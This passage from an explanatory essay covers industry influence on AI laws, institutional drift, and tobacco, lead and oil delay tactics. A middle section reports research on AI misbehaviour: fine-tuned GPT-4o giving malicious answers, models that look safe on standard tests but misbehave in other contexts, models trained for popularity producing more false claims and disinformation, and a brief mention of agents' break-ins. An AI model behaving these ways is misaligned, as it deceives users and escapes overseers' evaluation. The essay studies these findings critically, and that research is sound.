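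The European Commission had independent experts draft its code, and they took comments from about 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, complained that model providers got their own workshops with the drafters. Birhane and colleagues write that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. Google objected to compulsory testing by outsiders, but the final code still requires it for the riskiest models, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. Google signed the code anyway, while Meta refused.

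Most of the important changes to these four texts lightened developers' duties, and companies had publicly asked for several of those changes. This is good evidence of influence, but the definition of capture also requires that the public lost. Sponsors may initially ask for more than they expect to get, and some of the objections were reasonable. For example, a new state agency might have struggled to hire people who could judge a frontier model. Showing that the public lost requires evidence that the abandoned duties would have prevented enough harm to justify their burdens, but those duties have never been tried.

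Officials can also weaken rules on their own initiative. Platformer cites an Axios report that the Trump administration pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety and transparency bills. This would be capture only if industry influence explained the administration's position. The administration also had its own reasons to want fast development.

### Whether safety rules protect large companies

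Opponents of regulation often make Stigler's charge, arguing that strict safety rules would protect the largest developers from competition. One version is the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", which the economist Bruce Yandle proposed in 1983. He took the name from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them, and bootleggers profited from illegal sales while legal sellers were closed.

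The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many campaigners are sincere, but argues that their warnings make costly rules popular and that large companies then use their expertise and political contacts to shape those rules so that they hurt smaller competitors most.

Suppose an audit costs every developer $20 million a year. This is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million. If the small company closes, and the large one makes over $20 million a year more in profit without that competitor, the large company gains from the rule even if the audits never find anything. R Street thinks developers have a strong motive to seek such protection. The technical lead has passed between five or six companies, and quality-adjusted prices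 for generative models have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

R Street gives no example of an AI rule that has kept out a competitor, and the American laws passed so far are poorly suited to doing so. The heavier duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the small company in the example would be exempt. The cost of training may also be a much bigger barrier than any rule. One economist told Wei and colleagues that the argument about regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

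Ball opposes a central AI regulator, but he says the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He is at least as worried about industries that AI might displace. Doctors, lawyers and media companies could press a powerful regulator to slow AI down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review everything a model produces in their field. This would also be capture under the two-part definition if it harmed the public, even though AI developers would be among those harmed.

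Ball's remark has exceptions. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license the most capable models, a rule that could have favoured companies like his. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Dickinson notes that in March 2025 OpenAI recommended that the government ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer it described as state-controlled. The security concern may be real, but the ban would also have removed a cheap rival.

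Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that the techniques companies develop and present as answers to concerns about safety, fairness or privacy also help them influence the law. These techniques include model evaluations, alignment methods and federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' own devices. A company could claim, for example, that a strict privacy law is unnecessary because the data never leaves the phone. Tran and colleagues summarise the argument as a warning that technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. R Street, by contrast, fears that talk of safety helps developers obtain strict rules rather than avoid them.

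### How to tell the two charges apart

Companies that want weak rules should behave differently from large companies that want protection from competitors.

| Evidence | If companies want weak rules | If large companies want barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to change a draft | Fewer duties and smaller penalties for everyone | Costly duties that also cover small rivals |
| Exemptions for small firms | Large companies accept them | Large companies resist them |
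| Position of start-ups | The same side as large companies | The opposite side |
| After the law takes effect | Developers change little | Small developers leave and prices rise |

The evidence so far mostly supports the charge that companies want weak rules. The changes they requested to SB 1047 reduced its duties and penalties. Google and Meta opposed the bill alongside Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups. If Google and Meta had expected the bill to shut out new competitors, they should have welcomed it. They could still prefer a milder law that shut out competitors but burdened the two companies less, and this would be hard to detect until such a law had been in force for some years.

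Anthropic's support for frontier AI laws and its campaign gift could reflect conviction or commercial advantage. If it backed a requirement that would cost it more than it would cost its competitors, self-interest would not easily explain the choice. Its endorsement of SB 53 is weaker evidence of conviction, because it already published a safety framework and many of the law's requirements would change little about its practices.

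Both charges can be true of the same law. Dickinson writes that California passed a consumer privacy act in 2018 to head off a stricter ballot measure. Industry lobbyists softened its terms, but the remaining costs still burdened small firms most. He concedes that the act expanded people's rights over their data, so even a law that companies shaped in both ways may leave the public better off.

A match between a company's wishes and the final text does not by itself prove either charge. As Tran and colleagues note, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, a rule can suit one group without that group having captured the regulator. Records of meetings and of the wording that lobbyists supplied would help show who caused a change. Evidence about its effects has to come from places that made different choices. Starting in 2027, Illinois will require the independent audits that California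 dropped. If the auditors find serious breaches that developers had not reported, that would strengthen the argument that Californians lost something when Wiener removed the audit requirement. If they find little and smaller developers stop offering models in Illinois, that would support R Street's argument.

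## How an institution comes to act against its stated purpose

A company can lobby against a rule that its leaders sincerely want. One possible cause is institutional misalignment, a lasting gap that nobody chose between an organisation's stated purpose and what its internal rewards and outside pressures lead it to do. The cooperative whose managers' bonuses kept it open on Sundays is a simple example. The term does not cover a company that adopts a noble mission only to impress customers, because its leaders chose the gap.

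### Where the wording comes from

AI researchers call a system "aligned" when it does what people want. Economists had long written about aligning managers' interests with those of shareholders. Writers now apply the word to institutions too, but disagree on its meaning. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the degree to which an economy, a culture or a state satisfies what people want. A blog essay, *When Words and Works Diverge* (2025), compares an institution's declared purpose with its incentives and measurable effects, and describes many institutions as "internally rational while externally incoherent". *Wetware's Default*, a forum post, extends the idea to a whole civilisation that favours the short term. The blog essay and the forum post are informal, and neither tests its claims.

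These writers differ mainly on what an institution should be aligned with. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that calling an institution "aligned" means little without specifying whose interests it is aligned with. A drug company that raises its prices, for example, may serve its shareholders well at its patients' expense. Comparing an institution's conduct with its stated purpose avoids some of this difficulty because outsiders can read the purpose, but the institution can rewrite that purpose to match its conduct.

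### Emergent misalignment in language models

"Emergent misalignment" has a narrower, technical meaning. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that it did so 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide, because the team picked the eight for their interesting answers. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

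The leading explanation is that the training brings out a villainous character the model had already learned from earlier training data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to such characters. Strengthening one such pattern made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar patterns to web pages about villains and domination, but training on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart.

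Nadaf blocked the relevant patterns in one open model throughout its training, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also stopped showing the narrow behaviour it was supposed to learn, so the result is hard to interpret. The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the effect and preserved at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

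Other remedies may only hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations looked safe on standard tests but misbehaved when their instructions mentioned coding. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), later training on harmless material can conceal the effect in the same way.

Some of this carries over to institutions. Rewarding a narrow result can change conduct elsewhere even if nobody means harm, and inspectors can miss the change if their tests look nothing like daily work. But a company has no single set of internal numbers that training can shift, and its staff can object, resign or call a journalist. Betley's team also trained the model on bad conduct, whereas institutions usually drift while rewarding something harmless, such as sales. Researchers can compare a misaligned model with a copy trained on secure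 code, but they cannot rerun a company's history under different incentives. "Emergently misaligned" is therefore a metaphor when applied to a firm, and older research on organisations explains more.

### Four older explanations

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the simplest mechanism in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). Universities hope for good teaching but promote people for their publications, so lecturers neglect their students. American soldiers in the Second World War could go home when the war was won, while those in Vietnam could go home when their tour of duty ended, whatever they had achieved. Kerr thought this helped to explain why soldiers in Vietnam more often avoided combat.

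Employers often reward the wrong thing because they can't measure what they want. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them between product features and safety tests. The first 20 hours she spends on each task are worth $100 an hour to her employer, and any further hours are worth $20 an hour. She splits her time evenly, as her employer asks, and produces $4,000 of value a week.

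The employer then offers her $10 for each hour of work on features, which it can count, and nothing extra for safety tests, whose quality it can't judge. She spends all 40 hours on features. That work is worth $2,400, and after paying her a $400 bonus the employer has $2,000, half of what it had before. If she cared enough about safety to give up $15 for each hour of testing, the $10 bonus wouldn't change how she spends her time, but a $20 bonus would.

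Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay no bonus when an important task is hard to measure. The employer can also assign hard-to-measure tasks and easily measured ones to different people. An AI developer can apply this by keeping its safety researchers on fixed pay, away from product work. A bonus then can't distort their work, but a manager whose own pay depends on launches may still set their budget.

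The sociologist Robert Merton argued that people come to value a procedure for itself and forget its purpose. His essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) gives the example of Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with an American expedition. Officials refused him American citizenship because the voyage had interrupted the five years of residence he needed. The residence rule presumably existed to test an applicant's attachment to the country, but officials used it to reject someone who had been serving an American expedition. Similarly, an AI developer could come to treat publishing a safety report as the goal, whether or not the report changed a decision, and so could a regulator that counts the reports it receives.

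An organisation can also drift from its purpose through small exceptions. Engineers did not expect hot gas to damage the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. After the second flight, in 1981, they found damage, judged that the seals still had a safety margin, and approved more flights. They accepted more damage on later flights too. On the night before the *Challenger* launch of January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. NASA officials challenged their evidence, the company's managers withdrew the advice, and seven astronauts died.

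Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, although many people blamed them for knowingly gambling to keep to a schedule. In her account, years of accepted damage had changed what everyone considered normal, which she called the normalisation of deviance. If reviewers accept damage 20% worse at each review, the accepted damage more than doubles in four reviews, though nobody approved a doubling. An AI developer that accepted slightly worse test results before each release could drift in the same way. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise was different, because the company announced the change and argued for it.

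### Models that compete for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition can cause such drift in two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off. In each contest, a model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. Twenty simulated readers, all played by another model, each chose the version they preferred.

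El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In a second form of training, the models also learned to predict the readers' reasons. The researchers told the models to remain truthful throughout, and used GPT-4o to check the results for misconduct. The table shows the share of messages in which GPT-4o found misconduct, before and after the second form of training.

| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
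|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten comparisons. In one pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The exception was Llama on social media, where its disinformation fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular.

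The headline figures make the effect sound larger than it was. The paper's 188.6% rise in disinformation is for Qwen on social media, and it amounts to about three extra posts in every hundred. Qwen's false sales claims rose by 40% in relative terms, but training raised its win rate by only half a percentage point, so those claims can hardly have helped it much in competition. Because the table compares trained models with untrained ones, some of the increase could come from further training of any kind.

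Human readers preferred the pitches from Llama's trained version to those from the original in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This shows that the trained version's pitches were more persuasive, but not that the false claims made them so. Real customers can also return a product or warn others, and El and Zou acknowledge that people with outside knowledge might penalize made-up claims. The experiment still supports Kerr's basic point, because the researchers asked for honesty but rewarded popularity, and honesty fell on most measures.

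El and Zou also call this emergent misalignment, but they use the phrase more loosely than Betley's team did. Their models misbehaved on the task they were trained on, not on unrelated questions.

### OpenAI's path from non-profit to company

OpenAI is the best documented case in AI of an organisation whose funding came to conflict with its founding purpose. It began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that meant to benefit society by sharing its findings. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* reports that it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its models. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, and its total investment passed $13 billion by 2024. The investment agreement capped Microsoft's profit at 100 times its initial investment and gave it no seat on the non-profit's board.

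In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days under a largely new board. The non-profit legally controlled the company but could not enforce its decision.

Investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024. The money would become debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. That December, OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control, explaining that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It abandoned the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

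In October 2025 the two officials accepted a compromise. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider interests besides its shareholders'. Microsoft received about 27% of it, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and, by OpenAI's account, control of the business. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets and prioritize safety (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

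These documents show that OpenAI loosened the non-profit's control because it needed capital, and that two state officials resisted. They don't establish that the company does more harm than it would have under its old structure, or that a pure non-profit could have paid for frontier models.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign website, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, and concludes that it was never realistic to expect the mission to come before profit. The overlap gives most of the Foundation's directors a conflict of interest, but the website's conclusion is an inference about how they will vote. The deal with the states requires the company's directors to set aside shareholders' returns when they decide on safety and security, though outsiders can't easily tell whether they do.

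A scholar of non-profits noted in Mint that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission in its 2024 tax filing. The timing looks bad, but OpenAI's 2018 charter had already stated the mission without that word and promised safe AI in the next sentence. Critics could also point to the OpenAI Foundation's grants. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025 and held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The grants equaled about 0.025% of those holdings. But a foundation can't spend shares until it sells them, and this one had completed its restructuring only two months before the year ended and promised $25 billion for health and other causes.

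Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a rival developer, sued the company, accusing it of betraying its charitable mission. OpenAI replied that he wanted control for his own gain, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*. Each has too much at stake to be a reliable source on the other's motives.

Merton's explanation fits best of the older ones. OpenAI sought capital as a means to its mission, and investors' terms then became a reason to change the body that protected the mission. Vaughan's explanation fits poorly because OpenAI made its largest changes in public and under legal scrutiny. The restructuring was a deliberate choice, so it isn't institutional misalignment in the strict sense. The term would apply if OpenAI's leaders still wanted what the mission describes but the new structure led them to neglect it.

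### Institutions that served people because they needed them

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies a similar argument to whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people steer firms and governments openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also without trying to, because these institutions need them. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income. Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave even rulers who cared little for their subjects a reason to educate them and grant them rights.

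If AI did most of the work, institutions would depend less on people. Suppose a government raises 80 of its 100 units of revenue by taxing wages, and its leaders want a policy that would be worth 5 units to them but would cut wages by 10%. The policy would cost them 8 units in lost tax, so they drop it. If AI companies later supply 90 of the 100 units and wages only 10, the same policy costs 1 unit, and the leaders gain by adopting it.

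Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and depend less on their citizens' taxes. The evidence is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so a country with strong institutions may keep them even when its government needs its citizens' money less. But oil states still need human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, while a state with enough AI might not need them.

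An institution can come to act against its stated purpose without anyone planning it. AI companies already resist some rules to protect future profits, and states compete over AI for economic and strategic advantage. Each use of AI may make sense for the company or government that adopts it, but together these uses reduce what people can demand of institutions. Governments might respond by taxing AI profits and paying citizens an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer depend on them for revenue.

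This forecast concerns AI much more capable than what institutions use today, so it explains little about why AI laws have failed so far. But it is relevant to whether reform should wait, because if people's bargaining power declines as AI spreads, a reform they can win now may be out of reach later.

### Whether owners' interests explain as much

A sceptic can accept nearly all these facts and still see no need for a new concept. Investors want profit, managers who deliver it keep their jobs, and an appealing mission statement helps with recruitment. On this view, a developer that lobbies against audits is doing what its owners intend. This explanation is simple and clearly predicts that a company will support a rule when doing so is profitable. Calling the behaviour misalignment can also excuse powerful people by describing what they did as something that happened to them. Outsiders can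 seldom check whether executives chose a result or drifted into it.

Organisations also fail their owners, and some have no owners. NASA had no shareholders, and the loss of *Challenger* grounded the shuttle for more than two years. The engineer's employer lost half the value of her work because of a bonus it had designed itself. OpenAI had no shareholders in 2015, so shareholders' interests can't explain why it later sought them. The cost of computing power and its leaders' decision to compete at the frontier explain that better.

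Owners' interests are enough to explain most of what AI companies have done about regulation, because strict rules would cost the owners money. Misalignment adds more to the explanation when a company's conduct also hurts its owners. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 may be an example, since the company lost weeks of training because of them. To show that misalignment was involved, an investigator would need to establish that OpenAI had rewarded speed over supervision, not only that supervision had failed.

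The explanations also call for different remedies. If owners' interests are the obstacle, a reformer has to outvote the owners, compensate them or change who they are. Changing the owners won't be enough if the obstacle is internal rewards, because the same managers will keep earning the same bonuses. OpenAI could provide a test if its Foundation publicly backed a costly safety law and the company's lobbyists kept opposing it. Shareholders' interests could explain the lobbying only if the Foundation did not really control the company. If it did, internal rewards would be the more likely cause.

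## Tobacco, leaded petrol and fossil fuels: how three industries delayed regulation

Outsiders can rarely tell why an AI company opposes a rule, because they can't read what its managers write to one another. Lawsuits and journalists have made public many internal documents from tobacco, lead and oil companies. The histories of these industries therefore help answer five questions: what an industry knew and when, who would have paid for reform, what the industry did to prevent it, how long binding rules took once the evidence was strong, and what harm the delay caused.

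### Tobacco

Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a landmark medical article confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Experts close to the industry largely accepted the link within a few years. Three British tobacco scientists who visited American companies and laboratories in 1958 reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

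In January 1954, however, the companies told the public there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. They did so in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. The advertisement also called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business", as *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts in its comparison of tobacco and technology companies.

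At the same time, the companies set up a research committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Some of this was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects. They rejected proposals based on the view that smoking was dangerous, and paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the industry manufactured a scientific controversy by giving academics a financial stake in it.

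Tobacco companies had a lot to lose from reform, because the only reliable way to prevent the harm was to sell fewer cigarettes. An AI developer that has to pay for an audit, by contrast, can still sell its model.

Congress first required a health warning on cigarette packs in 1965. The warning was mild, and the same law stopped states from requiring a stronger one. Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971, but did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes until 2009.

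Tobacco companies also used voluntary promises to avoid binding rules. A 1989 planning document written for a large British-based company shows that the industry knew its voluntary agreements didn't work, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025). The companies promoted them anyway to keep out mandatory rules and gain access to governments. Industry documents also show that RJ Reynolds secretly created a group called Get Government Off Our Back in 1994 to fight federal regulation (Apollonio and Bero, 2007, *The Creation of Industry Front Groups*).

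The time gained by such tactics is usually hard to measure, since nobody knows when a rule would otherwise have passed. Landman and Glantz (2009) give one of the few measured delays. A Philip Morris strategy that the company called "sand in the gears" held up a federal assessment of second-hand smoke for two and a half years, until December 1992.

The tobacco industry's research bodies closed because of lawsuits. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states and agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and two similar organisations, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*. The settlement also helped the companies that signed it, because states passed laws making other cigarette makers pay into escrow accounts, which made it harder for newcomers to undercut the established brands.

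In 2006 US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades and barred them from re-creating their dissolved industry bodies in another form. She also ordered them to publish corrections, but legal challenges delayed these until November 2017.

Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that smoking had caused 17.7 million early deaths in the United States since 1964, and that efforts to reduce smoking had prevented another 8 million. Earlier action would probably have saved many lives. But the industry's campaign did not cause all 17.7 million deaths, since many people kept smoking after they knew the danger. Tobacco still kills over 8 million people a year worldwide, according to *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023).

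### Leaded petrol

In 1923 General Motors and its partners began selling petrol that contained tetraethyl lead, which stops engines from knocking. The following year five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) reports that the industry blamed such victims for careless work.

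Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned publicly in April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everybody would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation", as quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. The federal government held a hearing that May, and the sellers suspended sales. A committee then examined 252 drivers and garage workers and found no good grounds for a ban, but recommended that the government keep studying the question.

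The government left most of that work to the industry. Robert Kehoe was the chief medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati funded by lead, oil and chemical companies. He argued that everybody naturally has some lead in the body, that people excrete it about as fast as they absorb it, and that poisoning begins only above a high threshold. He also thought critics should prove actual harm before the government acted. To show that lead in the body was natural, he tested villagers in a remote part of Mexico and found lead in them too, but they ate from lead-glazed pottery.

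The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this view in 1965, estimating that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people naturally would. By then Kehoe's claims had stood for nearly 40 years. Bridbord and Hanson explain that the industry was the main funder of research on lead and health, and that some scientists could not publish without its approval. Kehoe could therefore ask for proof of harm while his sponsors paid for most of the research that might have provided it.

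Bridbord and Hanson were the two young officials who drafted the first federal limits on lead in petrol for health reasons. They worked for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which began work in 1970. They describe what happened after the agency proposed the limits in February 1972:

- A lobbyist offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary.
- Industry representatives met the head of the EPA to discredit Bridbord, and told the agency that people needed lead for healthy growth.
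- Witnesses at public hearings said that the rule could close as many as 50 refineries. One small, old refinery later closed, supposedly because of the lead rules.
- The federal health department also opposed the rule. Its officials doubted the evidence, resented the new agency, and feared that attention would shift away from lead paint.

A court ordered the EPA to decide whether to limit lead in petrol, and the agency issued its rule in December 1973. Makers of the lead additive sued and won at first, but the full appeals court upheld the rule in March 1976. Lead also ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce other pollution, so a separate rule required lead-free petrol for new cars.

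Widespread exposure had made the harm hard to detect. In the early 1970s, doctors worried about levels above 40 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Nearly every American child had more than 10, so researchers could not compare these children with others who had less. They could find harm at lower levels only after the phase-out began. The share of young children with more than 10 micrograms fell by 98% between the late 1970s and 1999–2002, and Bridbord and Hanson attribute most of the rapid decline to unleaded petrol.

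The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Innospec, a maker of the additive, kept selling it abroad and in 2010 pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each.

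### Fossil fuels

Exxon's scientists first warned its managers about global warming in 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared every temperature forecast they could find in the company's documents with observed temperatures. They found 16 forecasts in seven internal memos and five scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on how the researchers counted them and whether they allowed for differences between expected and actual emissions. On average, the forecasts predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in forecasts by academics and governments.

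The company's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would be detectable by about 2000. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, announced in 1995 that it had detected such warming.

Exxon's public statements were very different from its own forecasts. A 1988 memo advised the company to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, although Exxon's own 1982 forecast implied a difference of 1.3°C.

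Supran and Oreskes are not neutral, because they have given expert help to some of the governments suing oil companies, but others can check the forecasts in public archives. More importantly, Exxon knew about as much as academic scientists did and published some of its work, which limits what it can be accused of hiding. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had already estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Governments therefore did not need Exxon's files to see the danger, but the company made the public evidence look weaker than it was.

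Oil, coal and car companies also lobbied together through the Global Climate Coalition, which existed from 1989 to 2002. In 1995 its scientific advisers wrote that the basis for the greenhouse effect and for a human influence on climate was "well established and cannot be denied". Their draft also rejected the main theories of climate sceptics, but the coalition left that part out of the version it distributed. It campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, partly because of the coalition's input, according to a State Department briefing note for a meeting with the group.

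Limits on emissions raise costs for everyone who buys fuel or electricity, so many opponents besides oil companies contributed to the delay. The US Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The first large binding limits came in 2005, when the EU started its emissions trading system and the Kyoto Protocol took effect. American limits on greenhouse gases from new cars began with 2012 models.

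Because governments delayed, they had to cut emissions faster. The UN Environment Programme calculated in 2019 that countries could have kept warming to 2°C by cutting emissions by 0.7% a year from 2010. If they started in 2020, they would need to cut them by 2.7% a year.

### The three delays compared

| | Tobacco | Leaded petrol | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the industry knew** | Experts close to it accepted the link with lung cancer by 1958 | The additive killed workers in 1924; Henderson warned of wider poisoning in 1925 | Exxon's managers had warnings from 1977 and good forecasts by the early 1980s |
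| **Who would have paid for reform** | Cigarette makers and tobacco growers | Makers of the additive and oil refiners | Fuel producers and everyone who buys energy |
| **What the industry did** | Funded distracting research, made voluntary promises, created a front group | Funded most of the research, controlled publication, sued the EPA | Stressed uncertainty, lobbied against the Kyoto Protocol |
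| **Time from strong evidence to binding rules** | 15 years to US pack warnings (1950–1965); 59 to full federal oversight | 8 years to the first US limit (1965–1973), or 48 from the first warning | 26 years to EU limits (1979–2005); about 33 to US limits for cars |
| **What the delay cost** | An unknown part of 17.7 million early US deaths, 1964–2012 | Much of an estimated loss of 824 million IQ points in the US | Yearly emission cuts needed for 2°C rose from 0.7% to 2.7% in a decade |

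The length of each delay depends on when the evidence became strong. For leaded petrol, the EPA acted only eight years after Patterson's estimate, but the evidence itself came 40 years late, in large part because the industry controlled the research. An industry can delay a rule either by disputing the evidence or by making sure that few people collect any. For AI, the second method would be harder to notice, since nobody can point to the studies that independent researchers would have done with better access to the models.

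Even the shortest delay in the tobacco column would be a long time in AI. Fifteen years is longer than OpenAI has existed.

### Technology companies and academic research

Abdalla and Abdalla used the history of tobacco companies' research funding to ask whether technology companies' funding could have similar effects. They identified four reasons tobacco companies paid academics: to look responsible, to influence universities, to influence which questions scientists studied, and to find sympathetic experts. They then looked for equivalents among 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

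Abdalla and Abdalla's main evidence concerns computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from at least one of the companies. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, the share was 19 of 33 (58%). It rose to 32 of 33 when they also counted past jobs, internships and student funding.

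Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish the funding of another 118 professors, so the true share for all professors could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 118 had taken the companies' money, to 73%, if all of them had. The figures are also not evidence that companies singled out people who study ethics. Among all professors working on AI, 48 of 83 (also 58%) had received company money. A simpler explanation is that technology companies fund AI research generally, and many people who write about ethics also do other work on AI.

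The study shows that financial ties were common, but not that they changed anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove intent. Researchers know what tobacco companies intended only because litigation exposed the companies' documents, and no comparable set existed for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla do cite leaked material in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some papers. But tobacco companies' lawyers refused to fund work that admitted the danger, while AI companies have published research on the dangers of their own models, including OpenAI's study of how training can make GPT-4o malicious.

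Abdalla and Abdalla want people who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent of technology companies. They concede that this is difficult because much of the research requires access to systthat only the companies control. They suggest that a law could require companies to give outside academics that access.

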